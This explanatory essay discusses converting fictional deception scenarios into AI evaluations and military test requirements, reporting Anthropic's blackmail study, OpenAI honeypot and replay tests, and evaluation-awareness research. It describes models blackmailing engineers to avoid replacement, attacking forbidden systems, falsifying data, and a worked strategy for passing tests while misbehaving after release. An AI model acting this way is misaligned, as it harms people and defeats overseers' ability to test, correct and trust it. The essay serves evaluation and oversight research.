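Developers of language models already run many trials, and many of these use invented situations. A language model receives almost everything as text, so a tester can give it made-up emails, files and error messages in the same form as real ones. To turn the river story into a test, an engineer could send a planning model the eleven false launcher reports as though they had just come from drones, then record which crossing it recommended. The engineer would deceive the model, as the defenders do in the story, but would observe the result instead of making it up.

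A test based on an invented situation requires the model to treat the situation as real, whereas readers of a story know that it is fiction. Most of the best-known tests focus more on misconduct than on gullibility. They measure how often the model does something harmful when tempted.

### The invented company

The most famous example started as a detail in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document in which Anthropic reported its tests of the model. Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites the system card's figure of 84 per cent for how often it did so.

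Anthropic followed this up in June 2025 with a study of 16 models, also called *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers put the models in simulated companies and gave them control of an email account, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025). OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk* notes that the researchers did not request sabotage or use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules.

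In the blackmail version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Anthropic ran a control version in which the fictional company kept its existing plans and the new system would work alongside the old one. No model used blackmail in the control, so knowing about the affair was not enough to prompt a threat.

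An obvious objection is that the set-up was contrived, since few real inboxes contain a shutdown notice and the means to prevent it a few messages apart. In the study, Anthropic conceded that it had left the models few options besides failing or doing harm. It also suggested that putting the important facts so close together might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because a story would mention it only if it mattered. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments, but still advised caution about giving models both autonomy and sensitive information.

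That answer is reasonable as long as nobody treats 96 per cent as a forecast for real offices. The Chekhov's gun explanation can also be tested by placing the same two facts among hundreds of routine emails. If the rate then fell sharply, the models had probably been following the story's cues.

Anthropic found a more serious problem when it asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. Both figures are well below the 96 per cent found without the question, so asking it may have made the model more careful.

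By October 2025 Anthropic had stopped trusting some of these scenarios. It declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an expanded set involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, in a passage reprinted by Willison (2025). The model had often written, in all three kinds of scenario, that it was being tested. Because the set consisted of many variants of three plots, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised variants as tests when it didn't say so. Running each plot a thousand times would have given precise rates, but this recognition could have biased all of them.

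### Newer tests and their conflicting results

More recent tests are less dramatic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several, some by outside evaluators. One uses ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest exercises and planted a second, easier flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI built this *honeypot* after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which difficult ExploitGym problems played a central part.

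| Invented situation | Misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard hacking exercise with an easier flag outside the permitted target | Attacks the forbidden system | 55.4% | 0% |
| Browsing task with a message board that urges improper acts | Follows the board's instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Research on the welfare of AI models (Apollo Research) | Falsifies data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
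| Hard hacking exercise with internet access apparently left on by accident (UK AI Security Institute) | Attacks outside targets | Not reported | 12% |

In both hacking exercises, a model struggles with a very hard problem while a forbidden target is within reach. Astra broke the restriction in none of its honeypot runs but in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) in the other exercise. When the institute changed its instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. A developer who had run only the honeypot test could easily have concluded that Astra respects such limits. OpenAI warns that the zero rate comes from only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

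The institute used other language models to simulate every response from the outside world. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes identified real mistakes in the simulation. The institute can't yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the 12 per cent figure overstates the danger.

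OpenAI also built tests from 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model write that turn while another program simulated the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replays, against 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Several different models had produced that traffic, so differences between the replays and real work may not explain the whole gap. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real version from each pair, it picked Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

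### Why a passed test may mean little

Every test assumes that behaviour in the test is informative about behaviour in use. Kovařík and colleagues argue that this assumption may fail for a system that has an objective its developers don't want, the ability to plan, and enough knowledge of its circumstances to tell tests from real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the last condition crudely, since their software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

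Human engineers intended to cheat in that case, but a test can be cheated without anyone intending it. In one experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it during particular episodes. The population evolved to replicate quickly at all other times. The organisms hadn't planned this, which is why Kovařík and colleagues say their argument requires only a system that behaves *as if* it were strategic.

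In one example, a company puts a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and will release it for 10,000 tasks if it never writes insecure code in a test. An aligned assistant always writes secure code, while a misaligned one gains from each insecure program it delivers after release and gets nothing if the company never releases it. The company initially considers the two kinds equally likely.

The company might assume that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time, whatever the circumstances. Such an assistant would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so a clean record would be excellent evidence of safety. But a misaligned assistant that can always recognise a test will pass for certain, and the company could not use a clean record to tell it from a safe one.

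Now suppose that tests and real tasks look identical. A strategic assistant has to choose one probability *p* of writing insecure code, which applies to both. It will choose the value that maximises its chance of passing multiplied by the expected number of insecure programs:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*.

The maximum is at *p* = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten insecure programs. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the probability that it is misaligned from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent, which is much less reassuring than the company's first calculation but still useful. Doubling the number of tests would halve the expected damage, but the chance of passing would stay at 37 per cent because the assistant would become more cautious.

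Adding tests may not help if a model can tell that even some of its tasks are real. If one real task in a hundred contains something that could never appear in a test, a misaligned assistant does best by writing insecure programs only for those tasks, about a hundred in all, and behaving perfectly on the rest. It then passes every test, however many the company adds. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that more tests help only under particular assumptions about what the model can observe.

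These are toy models, and their inventors warn against applying the results to real cases without checking the assumptions. The even odds of misalignment are arbitrary, and the models assume the company notices every insecure program, which real testers won't. Critics could also object that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or that researchers will detect scheming by examining a model's internals. Kovařík and colleagues answer that both are guesses about future methods, and that the best response is to develop the methods and see whether they work. They give a similar answer to the opposite worry, that testing a superintelligent system is hopeless and creates false confidence.

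The argument is sound as a conditional. Anyone who relies on a model's clean test record has to explain why the model couldn't have recognised the tests, or why recognising them wouldn't have mattered. The argument doesn't show that any current model is misaligned or games its tests.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure recognition in three ways. They can ask the model, read the reasoning it writes before answering, or examine its internal activity.

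Estimates of how well models recognise tests are highest when researchers ask the models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

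Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked probably won't notice unprompted. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The style of a transcript also affects the result. All the models judged real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more lifelike than those written by other models.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found remarks about being tested in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. *A Calibrated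 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case from an Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a different model because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Internal activity is harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal signals could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present, but not that the models use it. In Anthropic's newer method, reviewers also examine internal readouts and score whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per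 cent for Claude Opus 5.5. It criticises Anthropic's system card for giving neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The criticism is fair, because the method would count a model that double-checks its work in case someone is grading it the same as one that avoids a shortcut it would otherwise take.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also describes a study of open-weight reasoning models in which such changes had little or no effect. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, even though the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

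A small experiment from November 2026 found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) took a test that gave models a chance to cheat and added one sentence to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the finding tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test also differs from letting it work this out for itself. But if Fable 5.2 sometimes recognised the test unaided, even the 34 per cent figure could understate how often it cheats when it doesn't suspect a test.

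Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In some earlier security incidents, models from developers other than OpenAI wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted outside their permitted scope. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity tests. A model that has encountered many realistic simulations may have some reason to suspect that a real system is another simulation, and that mistake can do damage even if no opponent has deceived the model.

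OpenAI calls reasoning about grading or oversight "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the story. Human players in a wargame know that nobody will die, and their commanders don't treat the game's casualties as a prediction. Model testers have the advantage of thousands of runs, but more runs don't correct the results if the model knows the scenario is invented.

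### The realism problem

More realistic invented situations help keep models from recognising tests when the situations are ordinary. A model that distinguishes tests from real conversations with an AUROC of about 0.88 might correctly flag 80 per cent of tests and wrongly flag 20 per cent of real conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, only about 0.4 per cent of the flagged conversations are tests. A model that changed its behaviour whenever something looked like a test would therefore nearly always be doing so with a real user.

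An extreme plot reverses these odds. Suppose that in one year ten real email assistants discover an affair by the engineer who is about to replace them, while laboratories run 10,000 tests with that plot. Even if every test were a perfect imitation, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 that any given case was a test. Correcting every date and email address would not change those odds, because the situation's rarity in real life gives the test away.

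Testers therefore face a trade-off between realism and reliably tempting the model. OpenAI's replays of staff coding are fairly realistic, but only 34 of Astra's 54,218 replays led to serious misconduct, so a test with a few hundred would probably have found none. An invented crisis presents the temptation in every run, but is much easier for the model to recognise as a test. One compromise is to use an ordinary obstacle as the temptation, such as an access control that blocks a routine task, though the results don't cover murder or blackmail.

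Models may be less likely to recognise tests of gullibility than other invented scenarios, because false reports commonly appear among true ones in any headquarters. The likely bias is also easier to predict. A model that treats the scenario as a test will probably check the reports more carefully, and so appear harder to deceive than it is.

### What stories and experiments lend each other

An experiment measures how often one model behaves a certain way in one set-up, and the result can quickly become obsolete. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of its runs, but its successor never did. A story can cover a system that nobody has built yet, such as a route planner in 2031, but nobody can run the story a hundred times to measure how often the system would behave as described.

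Stories give researchers situations to test. Kovařík and colleagues note that some behaviour long predicted in thought experiments, such as a machine resisting replacement, has begun to appear in tests. They don't conclude that thought experiments predict accurately, and they are right not to, because nobody has counted the thought experiments whose predictions failed. Models also learn from much of the internet, including old stories about machines that resist being switched off, so some of the resemblance may come from imitation.

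Experiments show writers which details a plot depends on. Suppose a writer wants a model to attack an outside company during a security exercise. The UK institute's results suggest that this is fairly plausible if the instructions don't mention internet access, and far less so if they forbid it. The writer then has to explain why the people running the exercise didn't forbid it, which probably makes for a better story.

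Authors want their scenarios to circulate widely, but publication can make a scenario less useful as a test, because a model may later learn from the text and recognise the plot. A laboratory that wanted to test a route planner against Liptak's wagon of phones would do better to keep the mechanism and change everything else, for example by replacing the wagon with a parked bus full of cheap tablets, moving the convoy to another continent, and leaving out the child.

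## From a scenario to a test requirement

An army considering buying such software also has to decide which test results would stop it from using the software. It can decide this in advance by setting a *test requirement*, a measurable condition that a system must meet in a stated test before anyone accepts or uses it. "The system shall resist deception" is not a test requirement, because the buyer and the developer could disagree about whether the same results were a pass.

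In Phelps's *Deceive or Die*, a towed hulk serves as a decoy destroyer and tempts an American headquarters into breaking radio silence. As a worked example, suppose the headquarters' software labelled the hulk a destroyer and put it at the top of the target list, a detail Phelps doesn't specify.

### From plot to pass mark

The conversion takes six steps:

1. Reduce the plot to a failure mode, a specific way of going wrong that would still make sense in a different story.
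2. State the conditions that produce the failure, in terms that a tester can reproduce.
3. Choose what to measure.
4. Set a threshold.
5. Specify what the opponent knows, what it can spend and how many attempts it gets.
6. Decide what happens if the system fails.

The failure mode here is that the software identifies a decoy as a warship because the decoy reproduces every signature the software checks. This description leaves out the Pacific, the submarine and the Chinese missiles, and it would also fit the river story if "launcher" replaced "warship". The other weakness in Phelps's plot, that the staff couldn't order any strike without revealing where they were, needs a separate requirement.

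The test conditions come from the details of the story. The hulk carries heaters, reflectors and radio repeaters. Nobody has a close-up picture of it, the staff can't ask for one without transmitting, and they think the opportunity will soon pass. Testers can reproduce these conditions and then remove them one at a time. If the software still reports a destroyer when the heaters are off, the deception needs less equipment than the story suggests.

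Testers have to measure both the share of decoys that the software identifies as warships and the share of real warships it identifies, because software that never identified anything would get a perfect score on the first measure. Similarly, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. A weapon that avoided unintended attacks only by never firing would not meet that definition.

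The threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose striking a decoy, and losing the headquarters as a result, is nine times as bad as sinking a real destroyer is good. The commander should then strike only if the odds that the ship is real are at least 9 to 1. Suppose also that the software correctly identifies 90 per cent of real ships. By Bayes' rule, an identification multiplies the earlier odds by 0.9 and divides them by the share of decoys that the software mistakes for real ships. The odds then reach 9 to 1 only if that share is at most a tenth of the earlier odds.

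| Odds that a contact is real before the software examines it | Largest acceptable share of decoys identified as warships |
|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 40% |
| 1 to 1 | 10% |
| 1 to 9 | 1.1% |

The lenient figure of 40 per cent is safe only while decoys are rare. If four decoys in ten worked, the opponent would probably build more, and the odds would fall. The buyer should therefore set the threshold as if the opponent would use as many decoys as it could afford, even if it has used few so far.

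The factor of nine is partly a judgement about lives, which engineers have no special authority to make. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk.

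They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. Comparing the software with officers still seems useful, since they would otherwise do the job, but matching them isn't enough. Officers in different headquarters make different mistakes, whereas a decoy that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every copy.

The requirement also has to describe the opponent. For the hulk, the buyer might give a red team public descriptions of the software, a month's record of how it classified real ships, enough money for an old hull and some commercial electronics, and thirty attempts. After each attempt, the red team would learn whether the software had reported a destroyer. Withholding the program from the red team makes the test easier to pass, but a real opponent might steal a copy. In RAND's image experiments, attackers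 without a copy of the classifier did almost as much damage as attackers with one.

Finally, the buyer has to decide what happens if the software fails, preferably before the test, because afterwards people may have a reason to explain the failure away. The army could reject the software, or use it only to suggest contacts for closer inspection. If the developer repairs the software instead, the red team needs new decoys for the next test, because a developer who has seen the old ones can train the software to recognise those and little else.

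### Requirements for the command software

The decoy destroyer scenario leads to at least five test requirements. The pass marks below are illustrative, and a real buyer would work them out from its own costs.

| Requirement for the software | Test | Pass mark | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn when a decoy could have produced all the evidence, and suggest an observation that would settle the question | Present contacts with and without such an observation | Warns about 95% of decoys; drops the warning for 90% of real ships once the observation arrives | Staff treat every identification as unconfirmed |
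| Identify few decoys as warships | Use decoy designs that the developers have never seen | At most 10% of decoys, and at least 90% of real warships | The software may suggest contacts but not targets |
| Show the operator how likely a decoy is | Show the estimate to half the officers and hide it from the rest | Officers who see it strike fewer decoys and almost as many real ships | Designers change the display |
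| Work safely with its operators | Have officers use it with as little time as they would get in war | Officers order strikes on at most 5% of decoys | The army changes the training or the display and repeats the test |
| Warn before recommending an action that would reveal the headquarters | Ask for recommendations during radio silence | Warns every time | Officers turn off strike recommendations during radio silence |

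It is useful to tell officers that a decoy could have produced everything seen so far, and to suggest evidence that would be hard to fake, such as a picture of sailors moving around on deck. Requiring a warning whenever all the evidence could come from one source would be simpler but less useful. A real destroyer's heat, radar echo and radio traffic all come from the destroyer, so the warning would appear for every ship and officers would soon ignore it.

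"One source" can also mean one supplier or one data feed. A warning about this is useful in its own right, because an intruder could forge everything that passes through the feed, as in Meier's scenario of forged satellite images.

The display could show the operator the chance that the target is a decoy. In the earlier ship example, it would give a 78 per cent chance of a real ship and a 22 per cent chance of a decoy, instead of the word "destroyer" and a score. This might not help, because officers who saw the estimate might order fewer strikes of every kind, so the test has to include real ships.

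Testers also can't work out how well officers and software perform together by testing each separately. Suppose the software misidentifies 10 per cent of decoys, officers working alone misidentify 20 per cent, and a strike needs both to be wrong. If their mistakes are independent, only 2 per cent of decoys will draw a strike. If the officers accept whatever the software reports, the figure is 10 per cent. Even officers who think for themselves may fall for the same decoys as the software, because the best decoys convince both.

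Time pressure probably makes this worse. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who has all afternoon to study a contact in a test may do much better than they would with two minutes.

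### What a clean record proves

Suppose the software faces 60 decoys and doesn't identify any of them as a warship. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If it were 5 per cent, the probability of 60 clean trials in a row would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

That is below one in twenty, so testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 5 per cent. If the rate were higher, they would see a record this good less than one time in twenty. With 300 clean trials, the limit falls to about 1 per cent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean trials.

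Allowing one failure makes the test longer. To establish the 5 per cent limit, a buyer needs 59 trials without a failure, or 93 if the software may fail once. For the 10 per cent limit in the table, the numbers are 29 and 46.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, expect safety-critical AI to need thousands of simulated missions or test cases, whereas a physical system might need only a few test conditions. They criticise the nine-level scale the Pentagon has long used to rate a technology's maturity. A system can reach level seven with a prototype that works in a realistic setting and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

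The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the navy builds six hulks and tests the software 50 times on each. That is 300 runs, but if the result depends only on the design of the hulk, they amount to six trials. Six clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent. Similarly, a test in which one officer examines 60 contacts mostly tests that officer.

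Above all, the limit holds only if future decoys resemble the ones in the trials. If the software relies on a language model, the model must also be unable to recognise the trials as tests.

### An opponent who learns

Suppose there are 50 practical designs for a decoy destroyer, and only one fools the software, but does so every time. Testers who choose designs at random will find a failure rate of 2 per cent on average. In 60 trials, they have a 30 per cent chance of never choosing that design and so reporting no failures. An opponent who finds it will succeed every time.

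With only fifty designs, the testers could try them all, but real decoys can vary in far more ways. Suppose a decoy's heat, radar echo and radio traffic each have ten settings, and only one of the 1,000 combinations fools the software. A red team that tries thirty combinations at random has a 3 per cent chance of finding that one.

Suppose the red team can tell after each attempt which of the three signatures were right, perhaps from changes in the software's confidence score. It can then vary all three at once and keep any setting that is right, so it will find the combination in at most ten attempts. The decoys and software are the same as before, and the red team succeeds only because it learns from its failures.

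An opponent at sea would rarely get such clear feedback, although it could watch which hulks attracted a reconnaissance flight. Defense One reports that Chinese military analysts urge planners to probe how enemy algorithms make decisions. A fixed set of decoys can't reproduce an opponent that probes and adapts, so the red team needs several rounds, with time between them to study the results and build something new.

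The red team's attempts are not a random sample, so two successes in thirty do not mean a failure rate of 7 per cent. Reporting how many attempts the team needed before its first success and how much it spent is more informative. The requirement could be that a red team with the stated knowledge and budget finds no working decoy in thirty attempts. A pass shows only that this team didn't find one. Testers also need random trials to measure ordinary mistakes, such as labelling a tanker a destroyer.

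A pass also becomes less reliable with time. Suppose an opponent has a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a decoy that works. The probability that it has one after a year is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72.

If the army repeats the red-team test every three months and fixes whatever it finds, the probability never rises above 27 per cent. That figure optimistically assumes the red team always finds whatever the opponent has found, and the 10 per cent is invented. But any steady rate of discovery will eventually make a single test before purchase worthless. Software updates are another reason to repeat the test, since a change that stops one decoy may let another through.

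### What the official rules require

American policy already includes many of these ideas. Under Directive 3000.09, tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive lists spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, as did the 2012 version, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Before an autonomous weapon is used, senior officials normally have to verify that its makers can reprogram it quickly and that someone will monitor its surroundings and data for changes. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if the countermeasures it is likely to meet differ substantially from those in the original approval.

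The directive doesn't give a number for "sufficient confidence" or state how many attempts the adaptive adversary gets. That is understandable in a policy that covers systems as different as missiles and drone boats, but it leaves the hardest decisions to each programme.

The directive might not apply to the command software in Phelps's story, because it covers only weapon systems. It would cover an autonomous missile that chose the hulk as its target, but might not cover a program that recommended the hulk to an officer, even if the officer always agreed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating a whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

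A Pentagon manual fills part of this gap. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers AI-enabled systems in general, and comes close to several of the requirements above:

- Testers must keep an independent set of test data that they do not share with the developers and that has no examples in common with the training data.
- They base this set on existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning, and include unfamiliar examples as well as false or mistaken inputs.
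- They evaluate the AI model together with the people and equipment around it.
- The test set can grow over time to cover more of the conditions that the system might face.

The second item gives scenarios an official way into testing, although planning scenarios are usually much drier than short stories. The manual is weaker on deliberate deception. It mentions adversarial attacks, but in a list of things that tests of the model "may" include. A system that handles accidental input errors well could still handle decoys badly, because an opponent chooses decoys that work.

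It also excludes generative AI until test procedures for such systems mature. That was probably reasonable in December 2024, given how little was known about testing them. But language models now help to run some decision-support systems, so the exclusion leaves out some of the software that most needs testing. A newer guide, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), recommends both adversarial and continuous testing, but only during development.

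### The state of the rules in late 2026

According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also calls for tests of security and reliability, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* appeared in July. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 text still appeared to be current in early December.

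Congress may write some of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill from June that would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work against adaptive adversaries. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be particularly useful for studying deception, since armies rarely publicise cases in which deception worked.

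The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has meanwhile lost most of its staff. It had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts in May 2025. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he justified the cuts by saying that some of the office's functions were redundant or non-essential and affected how quickly the military could deploy the best systems.

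Senator Warren's office (2026) cites an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, for the following figures:

| | Before the cuts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapons programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Fast-track programmes on the list | Not given | 15 of about 110 (February 2026) |

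Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reads the same audit differently and says the list had 173 entries before the cuts. It also reports that the office now has gaps in its knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes many of the false signals that a decoy ship would need.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Some of the office's staff feared that the armed services could use the fast-track route to avoid certain tests. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whatever route a weapon takes and whether or not the office oversees it, but that requirement is easier to ignore if nobody checks compliance. According to Warren's office, the testing office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website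 by the end of July 2026. Outsiders are therefore less likely to learn the results of its tests.

The effect on safety is disputed. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, and the armed services still have their own test teams. But a second opinion is especially useful when testing whether a system can be deceived, because a programme's own testers are likely to know which decoys its developers had in mind and may find it hard to think of others.

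### Requirements that came from real failures

Real failures have shaped American weapons-testing law more than stories about possible ones. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the Project On Government Oversight, recounts that Congress created the test office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed embarrassingly in tests. In 1986, after unrealistic tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle, Congress strengthened the law to include firing live weapons at vehicles. The television comedy *The Pentagon Wars* told the Bradley story only after the law had changed.

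None of the effects that Singer and Cole claim for *Ghost Fleet* is a test requirement, although an investigation could lead to one if it found a weakness and someone wrote down how to check for it. Legislators may find a jammed rifle more persuasive than a novel, but that is a poor reason to wait until a headquarters is lost to a decoy, because the loss would be far worse than running a test based on the story.

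### Fitting the last story told

One objection is that requirements based on stories will prepare armies only for those stories. After reading *Deceive or Die*, a developer could add ten thousand pictures of towed hulks to the training data and pass every test, but the opponent would then use a different decoy, such as a real ship with a dead engine and nobody aboard.

Several parts of the procedure reduce this risk. The failure mode doesn't mention a hulk, the developers never see the test decoys, and the red team may build whatever its budget allows. The buyer can also test the software on a decoy from a different story. If the software has learned to recognise real launchers and resists fake ships, but is still fooled by fake launchers, its developers have probably taught it about hulks and very little about deception in general.

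The objection is still partly right, because somebody has to imagine a failure before it can become a requirement, and a trick like the Marines' cardboard box is easy to overlook. The buyer could let the red team use some of its attempts on tricks that aren't tied to a listed failure mode. A repository of near misses would also help, since it would include failures nobody had thought to write about. Neither would make the list of failures complete, so a system that passes all its tests may still have a serious weakness.

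### Testing and delay

A more practical objection, suggested by Hegseth's complaint about speed, is that tests take time, and soldiers waiting for a better system have to fight with the old one. The old system may be a tired officer watching a video feed, who could be fooled by the hulk just as easily. A six-month delay is therefore not automatically the safe choice.

Browne and Bailey accept that extensive testing slows deployment and raises costs, but think it worthwhile because the consequences of a failure in combat could be much worse. Khlaaf and Myers West go further, arguing that a race to adopt AI with lower safety standards could itself put the United States at a disadvantage by giving its adversaries weaknesses to exploit. This argument is strongest for deception, because an opponent who discovers a decoy that works can save it for when it will do the most damage, whereas a random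 fault could occur at any time.

Much of the delay is also avoidable. Running 300 simulated trials at ten minutes each takes 50 hours on one computer, while 300 trials with real hulks at one a day take about ten months. The red team can search for promising decoys in simulation and then build only a few of them, to check that the software responds to real hulks as it did to simulated ones. If ten hulks at sea all gave the same result as the simulation, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that the two disagree no more than 26 per cent of the time. This is a weak guarantee, but the ten trials would take less than two weeks.

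The army could also start using the software before all the tests are complete if it limits the software's role at first. For example, the software could point out ships for officers to examine but not recommend strikes. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy defense secretary waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in an emergency. A waiver saves time but doesn't make the weapon harder to fool with a decoy, so the officers who receive the weapon should at least know which tests it has not passed.
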